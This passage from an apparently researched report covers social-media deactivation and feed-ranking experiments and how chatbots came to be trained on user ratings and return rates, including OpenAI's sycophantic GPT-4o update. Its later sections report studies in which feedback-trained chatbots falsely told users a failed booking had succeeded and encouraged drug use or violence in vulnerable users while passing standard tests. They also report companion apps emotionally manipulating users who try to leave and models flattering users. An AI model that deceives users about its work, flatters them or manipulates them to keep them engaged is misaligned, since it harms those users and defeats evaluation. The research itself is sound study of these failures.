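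Allcott and Gentzkow repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in 2020, this time with Meta. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) covers 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Meta employees worked on the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis, and the company could not block publication. The researchers offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the presidential election, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. Everyone therefore knew they were in a study about leaving, and the results measure the effect of five additional weeks away.

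People who left Facebook for the full six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. People who left Instagram improved by 0.041, but this result is less certain because it was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. Psychological treatments improve emotional state by an average of 0.27, so leaving Facebook helped about a fifth as much. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little to help*, which describes a deactivation experiment during the 2022 French election, gives a similar average improvement of 0.05 across several such studies.

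These small averages do not show that feeds in general have little effect. Phone tracking showed that people who left Facebook spent most of the time they gained on other apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on other apps. Someone who left Instagram and watched more TikTok was still using an engagement-ranked feed.

The participants were also unusual, since fewer than 53,000 of the 10.6 million Facebook users Meta invited agreed to take part and leave for the payment offered. These figures come from *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), which covers the political results. Unlike in 2018, leaving had almost no effect on polarization, though people who left Facebook seemed to know less about general news.

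### The dispute over adolescents

All the participants in the 2020 experiment were adults, while much of the public argument is about teenagers. In *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) argue that social media is unsafe for adolescents. Jonathan Haidt, a professor at New York University, had already made this case in his book *The Anxious Generation*. The two compare their role to a prosecutor's and rely on surveys, company documents and several kinds of academic study. Their critics read some of the same studies as showing small or uncertain effects.

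Researchers disagree about trials in which people cut down on social media or give it up. The psychologist Chris Ferguson combined 27 studies and found an average benefit too small to distinguish from zero. Haidt and Rausch reply that he mixed very different trials and outcomes. They cite reanalyses of his data and a newer review of 32 trials with 5,544 participants.

| Trials and outcome | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
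|---|---|
| Ferguson's 27 studies | 0.088 (range −0.018 to 0.197) |
| Ferguson's data, trials under a week | −0.175 |
| Ferguson's data, longer trials | 0.156 |
| Newer review, depression | 0.19 |
| Newer review, anxiety | 0.28 |
| Newer review, well-being | 0.22 |

Haidt and Rausch suggest that people feel irritable for the first few days, as in withdrawal, and improve later. This is plausible, but researchers who divide up studies after seeing the results can find a pattern by chance. The newer trials averaged only about 170 people each, and small trials that find nothing are less likely to be published. The much larger 2020 experiment found a smaller effect after six weeks. The trials also may not apply to younger teenagers. One that Haidt and Rausch consider especially important enrolled 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, who improved after three weeks of limiting use to an hour a day.

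The communication researcher Jeff Hancock and colleagues reviewed 226 studies and found almost no correlation between social media use and overall well-being (0.01). The correlations were larger for depression (0.13) and anxiety (0.18), but a correlation of 0.13 means that use accounts statistically for less than 2% of the variation in depression (0.13² ≈ 0.017). The psychologist Candice Odgers argues that young people who already have mental health problems use social media more or differently. Haidt and Rausch respond by citing studies in which heavy use came before depression, though they accept that some studies find effects in both directions.

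Even small average effects can matter when millions of people use a product. If 10% of teenagers had severe symptoms of depression, symptoms followed a bell curve, and everyone improved by 0.19 standard deviations, the share with severe symptoms would fall to about 7%. With an improvement of 0.06, as in the Facebook experiment, it would fall to 9%. Haidt and Rausch estimate that 39 million Americans aged 10 to 19 use social media, so one percentage point is nearly 400,000 people. The calculation assumes that a benefit measured over a few weeks would last and would apply equally to teenagers.

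The two sides also differ over how much proof to require. Haidt and Rausch ask only whether harm is more likely than not, because they think children would lose little if their access were delayed unnecessarily. But in a survey they cite, 52% of American teenagers said social media made them feel more accepted or supported in hard times, so some could lose a substantial benefit.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of ranking. Haidt and Rausch also cite studies from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, but fast internet brought much more than social media. Another study found more symptoms of mental illness among American students as Facebook spread from college to college, starting in 2004. Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed during that rollout. If Facebook caused those symptoms, engagement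 ranking was not the reason.

### Changing Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

The academics who worked with Meta in 2020 also tested changes to the feed. Guess and colleagues switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their affective polarization, or dislike of the other party's supporters, did not change significantly.

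A second trial removed reshared posts from the feed. People saw much less political content from untrustworthy sources and clicked on partisan news less often, but their opinions did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment that cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 users. That change also had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including affective polarization.

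When the results appeared in July 2023, Meta's Nick Clegg said they added to research finding little evidence that key features of its platforms alone cause harmful polarization. The word "alone" made this a fairly careful claim, but Ravi Iyer and Juliana Schroeder objected in *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023) that Meta and others were reading too much into the studies. Iyer had spent more than four years at Facebook trying to improve its effects on society. He and Schroeder argued that the main criticism of engagement ranking is that it rewards publishers and politicians for divisive posts, which the trials did not test.

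They also thought a chronological feed was a poor comparison. Facebook's feed draws on pages and groups as well as friends, so chronological order gives the most space to whoever posts most often. And people's political attitudes rarely change because one source of information changes for three months. Facebook had seen the same problem in an internal study, in which large ranking changes had no effect on general measures of well-being. Its researchers suggested asking people about particular bad experiences instead.

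Facebook temporarily boosted high-quality news publishers in the comparison group's feed while the trials were still running, so for part of that time the trials compared the chronological feed with a milder version of the usual one.

The trials are good evidence that altering one adult's feed for three months does little to change that person's politics. They also show that ranking can improve a feed in one way while making it worse in another. Facebook's ranked feed showed people less untrustworthy material but more incivility than a chronological feed did.

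### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranked feed would have shown each of 806 users and the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

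The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also expressed more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or own side, by 0.24 standard deviations, and made readers feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17.

Users liked the tweets in the ranked feed slightly better than those in the chronological feed overall, by 0.06, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that measured only time spent would have concluded that ranking served users better, even in politics, where users said it served them worse.

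Milli and colleagues then picked out the ten tweets that each user most wanted to see. These were less angry and less hostile than the ones Twitter had ranked highest, but they were less hostile mainly because they contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both sets. Many users endorsed hostility toward their opponents when asked, so engagement ranking was not the only reason people saw hostile posts.

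The audit recorded only users' immediate reactions at one point in time. The ranked feed could also include posts from accounts that users did not follow, which may explain some of the difference between the feeds. But the researchers compared two feeds for each person, so the results can't simply reflect angry people using Twitter more.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Outside researchers usually need a platform's help to run an experiment on its features, and they rarely get it (Tucker and Allen, 2025, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*) ran one without the platform's help by building a browser extension that reordered posts on X, formerly Twitter, before the user saw them.

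A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party's supporters or support for political violence, and a post with at least four counted as hostile. Over ten days in the summer of 2024, 1,256 Americans used the extension. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds.

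Participants rated their warmth toward the other party's supporters from 0 to 100. Moving hostile posts down raised the rating by 2.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06. Adding hostile posts lowered it by 2.48 points, with an interval of 0.17 to 4.79. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the first result to about three years of change in national attitudes. The last survey took place the day after the trial, so nobody knows how long the increase lasted. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared in the final survey.

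About 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so expectations are less likely to have biased their answers, which was Meta's objection to Project Mercury. The exact sizes of the effects are less certain, because one group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the other saw 23% more, yet their feelings changed by nearly the same amount.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement, but their trial could not have detected the small changes that matter to a company. People who saw fewer hostile posts averaged 1.49 sessions a day, compared with 1.53 in the comparison group. That 2.6% difference could easily be due to chance, yet Meta approved a change to Instagram's ranking for a gain in sessions about one-fortieth as large.

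The experiment tested the effect of hostile posts, not of engagement ranking. Political posts drew more engagement than nonpolitical ones, but hostile political posts drew no more than other political posts. An engagement-ranked feed may therefore increase hostility partly by showing more political posts.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

In the most direct test of a platform's own ranking, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to X's ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could test the effects of starting to use the ranked feed as well as stopping.

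People who switched to the ranked feed used X more, and over seven weeks their views on policy and current events became slightly more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching away from the ranked feed had no comparable effect.

The researchers explain the asymmetry by noting that the ranked feed led people to follow more conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing even in chronological order. This could also explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect in 2020. By then, ranking had already influenced whom people followed, and turning it off did not undo those choices. Alternatively, people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

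A shift toward conservative views is evidence that ranking can influence opinion, but it doesn't show that ranking does harm. The shift also can't be attributed to engagement optimization alone, because a platform's ranking may reflect its owner's preferences. Gauthier and colleagues found that neither switch significantly changed affective polarization or well-being, which are outcomes closer to harm.

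This does not necessarily contradict Piccardi and colleagues, who removed nearly all hostile posts from the top of people's feeds. Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds with similar shares of political posts, 50% in the ranked feed and 47% in the chronological one.

### What trials on individuals can miss

A trial measures the difference between two groups, so it misses anything that ranking does to both. Suppose 30 of every 100 posts in a ranked feed are hostile, compared with 25 in a chronological feed. The measured effect of ranking would be five hostile posts per 100. But if publishers write more aggressively because ranking rewards it, a chronological feed on a platform that had never used ranking might contain only 15. The full effect would then be 15 posts per 100, three times the measured effect. The Polish party described this kind of effect when it told Facebook that it had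 turned more negative after the 2018 ranking change.

Because of the collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, a trial that removes one student at a time while their friends stay may also underestimate the benefit of everyone leaving.

A trial may also overestimate a platform's harm. People who leave Facebook can still hear news from friends who stayed, but if everyone left, some of that information might not reach anyone. Publishers would also adapt if every feed were chronological. They would have a reason to post constantly, which could make feeds worse than the one in the 2020 trial. Effects can also fade, as Milli and colleagues acknowledge about the reactions they measured. A trial that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that a platform is harmless, but the platform's critics can't assume that the effects the trial missed were harmful.

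A change can also harm some people without moving the average, for example by making 2% of users much worse off and the rest slightly better off. Finding the 2% takes a very large sample or a good guess about who they are. In 2020, Facebook's effect on mood seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and Instagram's from women under 25, but the researchers had not planned those comparisons.

### What outsiders had documented by the mid-2020s

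The best-documented effect of engagement ranking is on what people see. Twitter's ranking showed people angrier and more partisan posts than they would otherwise have seen from the accounts they followed, and it selected political posts that they wanted less. There is also good evidence that hostile posts make people feel angrier as they scroll and, at least briefly, colder toward political opponents. But no trial had found that turning a platform's own ranking on or off changed polarization.

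The evidence on mental health is about using social media, not about how feeds are ranked. Leaving Facebook for several weeks slightly improved the mood of adults who agreed to do so. None of these ranking trials enrolled anyone under 18, so whether engagement ranking makes social media worse for teenagers' mental health remained untested.

Much of the evidence on ranking also came late. Milli and colleagues published their audit in 2023, three years after Facebook weakened a change to how it ranked posts rated "bad for the world" because sessions fell. At the time, the company's own experiments were a better guide to the effects of ranking than anything outsiders had been able to publish.

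## Chatbots acquire return rates and user ratings as targets, 2021–2026

OpenAI had to confront users' emotional attachment to companion chatbots, which people use as friends, partners or fictional characters, before it had a chatbot of its own. In 2020 the companion app Replika ran on a language model that OpenAI offered to outside developers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that many people fell in love with their Replika companions. When the app began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts.

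Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicide and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the model was risky. Others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. Zuckerberg had argued much the same when he refused to disable Instagram's beauty filters. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger later said that training chatbots to keep people coming back had carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

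### How Chai trained for longer conversations

The team behind Chai, another companion app, published its method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023). The team assumed that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it longer and come back more often, and described retention as the metric that companies often ultimately want to raise. But measuring 30-day retention takes a month, so the team looked for signals it could collect from every message.

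The team started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. The team then trained a smaller reward model to predict whether a user would find a reply engaging. It took the labels from users' behavior in 50 million recorded conversation excerpts instead of paying people to judge replies. One label recorded whether the user kept talking after a reply, and another recorded whether the user pressed a button to get a different one. In the live app, the chatbot wrote four replies to each message and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

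Chai's method works like a feed's ranking score, except that the software chooses among replies it has written. Chai's first label credited a reply when the user wrote back, much as Facebook's MSI metric gave a post points for a comment.

Chai tested three reward models on separate groups of new users for 30 days and compared them with a chatbot that had no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
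|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures are relative and have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. For example, if 10% of new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30.3% gain would raise that to about 13%.

Irvine and colleagues also report conversations up to 70% longer in some tests, and their summary suggests that this raised retention, but the table gives little support for that. The model that lengthened conversations most had the smallest effect on retention, while the one that avoided unsatisfactory replies hardly lengthened them but brought back many more people. A company that stops targeting time spent but still targets retention is therefore making a real change. Retention may also be closer to what users want, since people usually ask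 for another reply because they dislike the first.

However, Chai did not measure whether its users were better off. It counted a user who returned to the chatbot on day 30 as a success, even if they returned because they could not give up the comfort it gave them.

The experiments also show why a company might prefer to train on user behavior rather than ratings. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so the ratings did little to separate good replies from excellent ones. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Each tenfold increase in behavioral data, however, added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, which gives an advantage to apps that already have many users.

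### OpenAI starts to measure return

OpenAI had little experience with consumer products when it released ChatGPT as a demonstration in late 2022. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how many people used it each hour, day, week and month. He called the decision "controversial at the time" because researchers, who were used to judging their work by how impressive it was, asked why usage mattered. By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

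OpenAI also trained GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model in May 2024, on user preferences. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) describe the method in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal story that also appears in Low (2025), *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question and recorded which they preferred. Engineers trained the model on those choices, a method that staff called LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

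Early versions trained heavily this way were not much better at science or reasoning in OpenAI's own tests, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers. OpenAI displayed daily user counts on internal dashboards and told employees how much GPT-4o had contributed to them. One person who worked on the model called the increase a "wow" bump. This recollection is weaker evidence than a controlled test because it is anonymous and ChatGPT was growing quickly anyway. Some employees warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using them in later updates.

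### The version called HH

For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, engineers made many versions and ran an A/B test on the handful that scored highest in intelligence and safety evaluations. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version called HH won. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Before the release, HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. A member of the team said HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on April 25.

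OpenAI's account confirms much of this. The company wrote that some expert testers had found the behavior slightly off, but that it launched the update because the people who tried it had responded well. It also wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing, which is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel on the subject. Perhaps the discussion there never reached the formal review. Either way, managers knew that experienced testers had doubts. OpenAI mentioned only "usage patterns", so the claim that HH won on daily return comes only from the four employees, and neither account gives the size of its advantage.

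OpenAI's decision resembles Facebook's choice in 2020 to weaken its demotion of posts that users considered "bad for the world". In both cases, the company gave more weight to a gain in use than to evidence of poor quality. Facebook's engineers had survey answers and a model that predicted them, while OpenAI's testers had only their judgment to set against an A/B test, because the company's launch process did not include a sycophancy test. OpenAI had already told its models to avoid sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

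### How user ratings outweighed the main reward

OpenAI published two explanations within days of withdrawing HH. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, dated May 2, says the update added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

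A reward can lose influence even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a model of users' ratings scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1, the totals depend on the weight of the ratings.

| Answer | Total with no ratings | Ratings weighted 0.3 | Ratings weighted 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
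| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.14 |

With these invented numbers, training favors the candid answer until the weight of the ratings passes 0.5. Suppose two engineers each propose a change that adds 0.3 to that weight. Each tests their change alone, finds that training still favors candid answers, and approves it. Together the changes add 0.6, so training now favors flattery.

In an early assessment, OpenAI said it suspected that something similar had happened. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding from the internal investigation, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

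Ratings are somewhat useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But giving ratings too much weight can make the answers worse, as with the hearts in Meta's chatbot experiment.

### A fast but partial rollback

Users noticed the flattery almost immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By late Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

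OpenAI corrected ChatGPT faster than Facebook made any of the feed corrections described in its documents. Facebook gave an angry reaction five points at the start of 2018 and took more than two and a half years to cut that to zero. One reason is that anyone could post a screenshot of an absurd ChatGPT answer, and other people could see at once what was wrong. A Facebook user sees one feed and can't tell which posts a different formula would have put there. OpenAI could also undo most of the change by restoring an older model, whereas publishers and political parties had adapted to Facebook's ranking.

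The version that OpenAI restored, called GG, was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman described as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding. GG was again the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. The rollback removed the version that had embarrassed the company but left a milder form of the same fault in place for more than three months, until OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default in August.

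During that period OpenAI had little idea how many conversations were going badly. Its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In this respect OpenAI knew less about its users than Facebook had in 2019, after two years of surveys on problematic use.

OpenAI promised to let problems with personality and other behavior block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence is a tester's judgment. Meta's team for break reminders had worked under nearly the opposite rule, in which lost growth could rule out a design. OpenAI's promise is stronger than an ordinary guardrail metric because it covers faults that nobody can yet measure. But it also depends on managers giving up a measured gain because of a colleague's impression, and they had just declined to do that.

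### What OpenAI says it optimizes for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added that less time in the product is often a sign of success, and that useful answers should persuade people to keep subscribing. But it also said it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

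YouTube had made the same inference from watch time in 2012. Judging by the Chai results, OpenAI had chosen a better metric than minutes or clicks. But if the four employees are right about HH, OpenAI's own test had shown only four months earlier that people can return more often to a worse chatbot.

OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. They were on by default, unlike Instagram's opt-in Take a Break feature, which hardly any teenagers used. The reminder was worded as a question about whether it was a good time for a break, and users could dismiss it with one tap on "Keep chatting".

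### Users ask for the warmer model

A few days later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable". Many users found the new model cold, and some said they had lost a friend. By August 8, Altman had agreed to let paying subscribers keep GPT-4o and said OpenAI would "watch usage" when deciding how long to offer older models (post quoted in Willison, 2025). A week later he promised to make GPT-5 warmer, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025).

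This episode complicates the comparison with feeds. In Facebook's "bad for the world" test, what users did conflicted with what they said, but GPT-4o's supporters both used the model and asked for it back. However, the protesters were probably the users most attached to it, and attachment was part of what worried OpenAI's safety staff.

OpenAI continued to adjust its models' tone, letting users choose personalities such as "friendly" or "quirky". In October 2025 it said that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations, reversing its policy from the Replika period. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. In January 2026 it made the default personality of one version of GPT-5.2 "more conversational", according to its *Model Release Notes*. A model can be kind and still disagree, but a company that judges warmth by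 preferences and return rates may have trouble telling it from sycophancy, as happened with HH.

### Orange and red alerts

That October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. He also wrote that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant adding at least 10 million.

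OpenAI's target counted people, unlike Facebook's 2015 goals for time spent, so longer conversations would help meet it only if they also brought more people back. Still, OpenAI set this growth target two months after saying publicly that it mainly cared whether people got what they came for.

In early December Altman declared a "code red" because Google was catching up. In a memo, he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Such signals had helped make GPT-4o both popular and sycophantic. Schechner and colleagues report that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it. A spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. OpenAI also says it changed its training so that feedback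 cannot become too powerful, but it has given no weights or test results to support this.

OpenAI faced pressure from a rival, as Meta did from Snapchat and later TikTok. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's reporting that ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI was struggling to keep subscribers. In 2026 OpenAI planned to shift its attention toward coding tools and business customers, according to CTech's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy*.

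### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It said in its announcement that newer models had the qualities people liked and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal, in a story republished by To Vima, that officials had also said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer ones. Instagram had similarly given only some of its reasons for making hidden like counts optional, but the reason it left out was commercial.

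The 0.1% figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model. Only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to find it in a submenu for each new chat. Fortune (2026) estimated that 0.1% was about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users, while the Journal said it could be hundreds of thousands. The higher estimate fits better with other reporting on ChatGPT's audience.

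OpenAI did retire a model that people inside the company credited with big jumps in daily use. But nearly everyone had moved to its successors by then, so OpenAI gave up much less than it would have in April 2025.

Lawyers for users who died or were harmed say their lawsuits forced OpenAI to act. They allege that the company put engagement ahead of safety, and a California judge consolidated 13 cases around the time of the announcement. Employees gave reporters a detailed account of HH, and OpenAI confirmed part of it, but this evidence is not yet as strong as the evidence on Project Daisy, which includes company test results.

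### Chatbots that write first

Meta applied another method from feeds, the notification, to its chatbots. In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for Project Omni, which trained chatbots to send follow-up messages without being asked. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes the guidelines as saying the project would provide value for users and help to improve "re-engagement and user retention". People created these chatbot characters with a Meta tool called AI Studio, and the characters could refer to earlier conversations.

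According to The Decoder, Meta let a chatbot write first only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and the chatbot had to stop if the person didn't answer the follow-up. A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the feature would let people continue exploring topics that interested them and have "more meaningful conversations" (quoted in heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*). Facebook used a similar phrase for its feed in 2018.

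The limits protect people from a stream of unwanted messages. They may also bring people back more often, as sending fewer notifications eventually did in Facebook's year-long experiment. A message from a character that remembers the user is likely to be more relevant than most notifications, and harder to ignore for someone who thinks of the character as a friend.

In September 2026 Meta extended the idea of chatbots writing first from characters to a personal assistant. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes the new agent as one that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". An assistant often has a good reason to write first, such as a changed flight or an approaching deadline. But a return rate counts a visit the same whether it follows a useful warning or an idle suggestion.

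## What engagement-seeking chatbots do to their users, 2023–2026

By 2023 Chai and OpenAI were measuring whether people came back to their chatbots. Separate research, most of it published from late 2024 on, examined how the chatbots affected those people. Some researchers trained models on users' approval and studied how the models changed. Others randomly assigned people to chatbots that behaved differently. Surveys of people who already used companion chatbots cover longer periods, but if they link chatbot use to loneliness, the reason may be that lonely people use chatbots more.

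### Models trained on approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Instead of people, other language models simulated the users and rated the chatbot's answers. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot toward the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones.

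Researchers started with a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. In one task, users wanted to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. They gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had gone through. In another task, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training, because they rated it highly when it did.

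Those results follow fairly directly from how the researchers set up the ratings. More surprisingly, when only 2% of the therapy chatbot's users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them from background details and gave them that encouragement, while giving nearly everyone else sensible advice. At first the details suggested that these users were gullible, but the targeting also appeared when they didn't.

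A company that judges a model by its average behavior could easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted the 2% scored about the same as the original. The researchers then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations worked better in some tasks, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking.

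Larger models from Google's Gemma family developed similar faults, so the problem was not limited to one small model. But because software supplied all the ratings, the experiments can't show how many real people would reward harmful answers. In Meta's heart-emoji experiment, training on real users' approval also went wrong, although the endless goodbyes it produced were harmless. Training models to be warmer may also make them more sycophantic. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which it did, especially toward users who had revealed that they were vulnerable.

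### Chatbots that resist a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, especially after a long conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond. They had GPT-4o pose as a user of six popular apps, chat for four exchanges and then say it was leaving. They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative.

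The share was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.ai and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no such replies. In some replies, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon. In others, it suggested that it would suffer or that the user would miss something.

The audit doesn't show why the apps responded this way. Chai had published a method for training chatbots to prolong conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of these responses apart from Flourish. Some of the clingy responses may come from characters whose creators wrote them to be possessive.

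To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave each person one of six replies, and the person could leave at once or keep chatting for up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Seconds spent afterward | Messages sent afterward | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
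|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues report that these replies increased the number of messages by up to 14 times, from a baseline close to zero. The most effective reply added about three messages and 82 seconds. It worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a 15-minute one.

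People stayed longer out of curiosity or annoyance, not enjoyment. The annoyed ones were writing back to the more forceful replies. Of 250 sampled people who answered a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. The harm is small but clear, because the replies kept people in a conversation that most of them were trying to end.

The experiments measured how long people stayed, not whether they came back. A company that tracks return rates would probably abandon the cruder tactics, since people who saw them were much more inclined to quit. It would have less reason to stop hinting that the chatbot had more to say, which kept people longest and did not significantly increase their intention to quit. The participants had only just met the chatbot, so the effect could be quite different on someone who had talked to it for months.

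### Flattering advice

Flattery can make people more willing to return to a chatbot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, thousands of questions about personal behavior. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. The questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with these writers 51% of the time.

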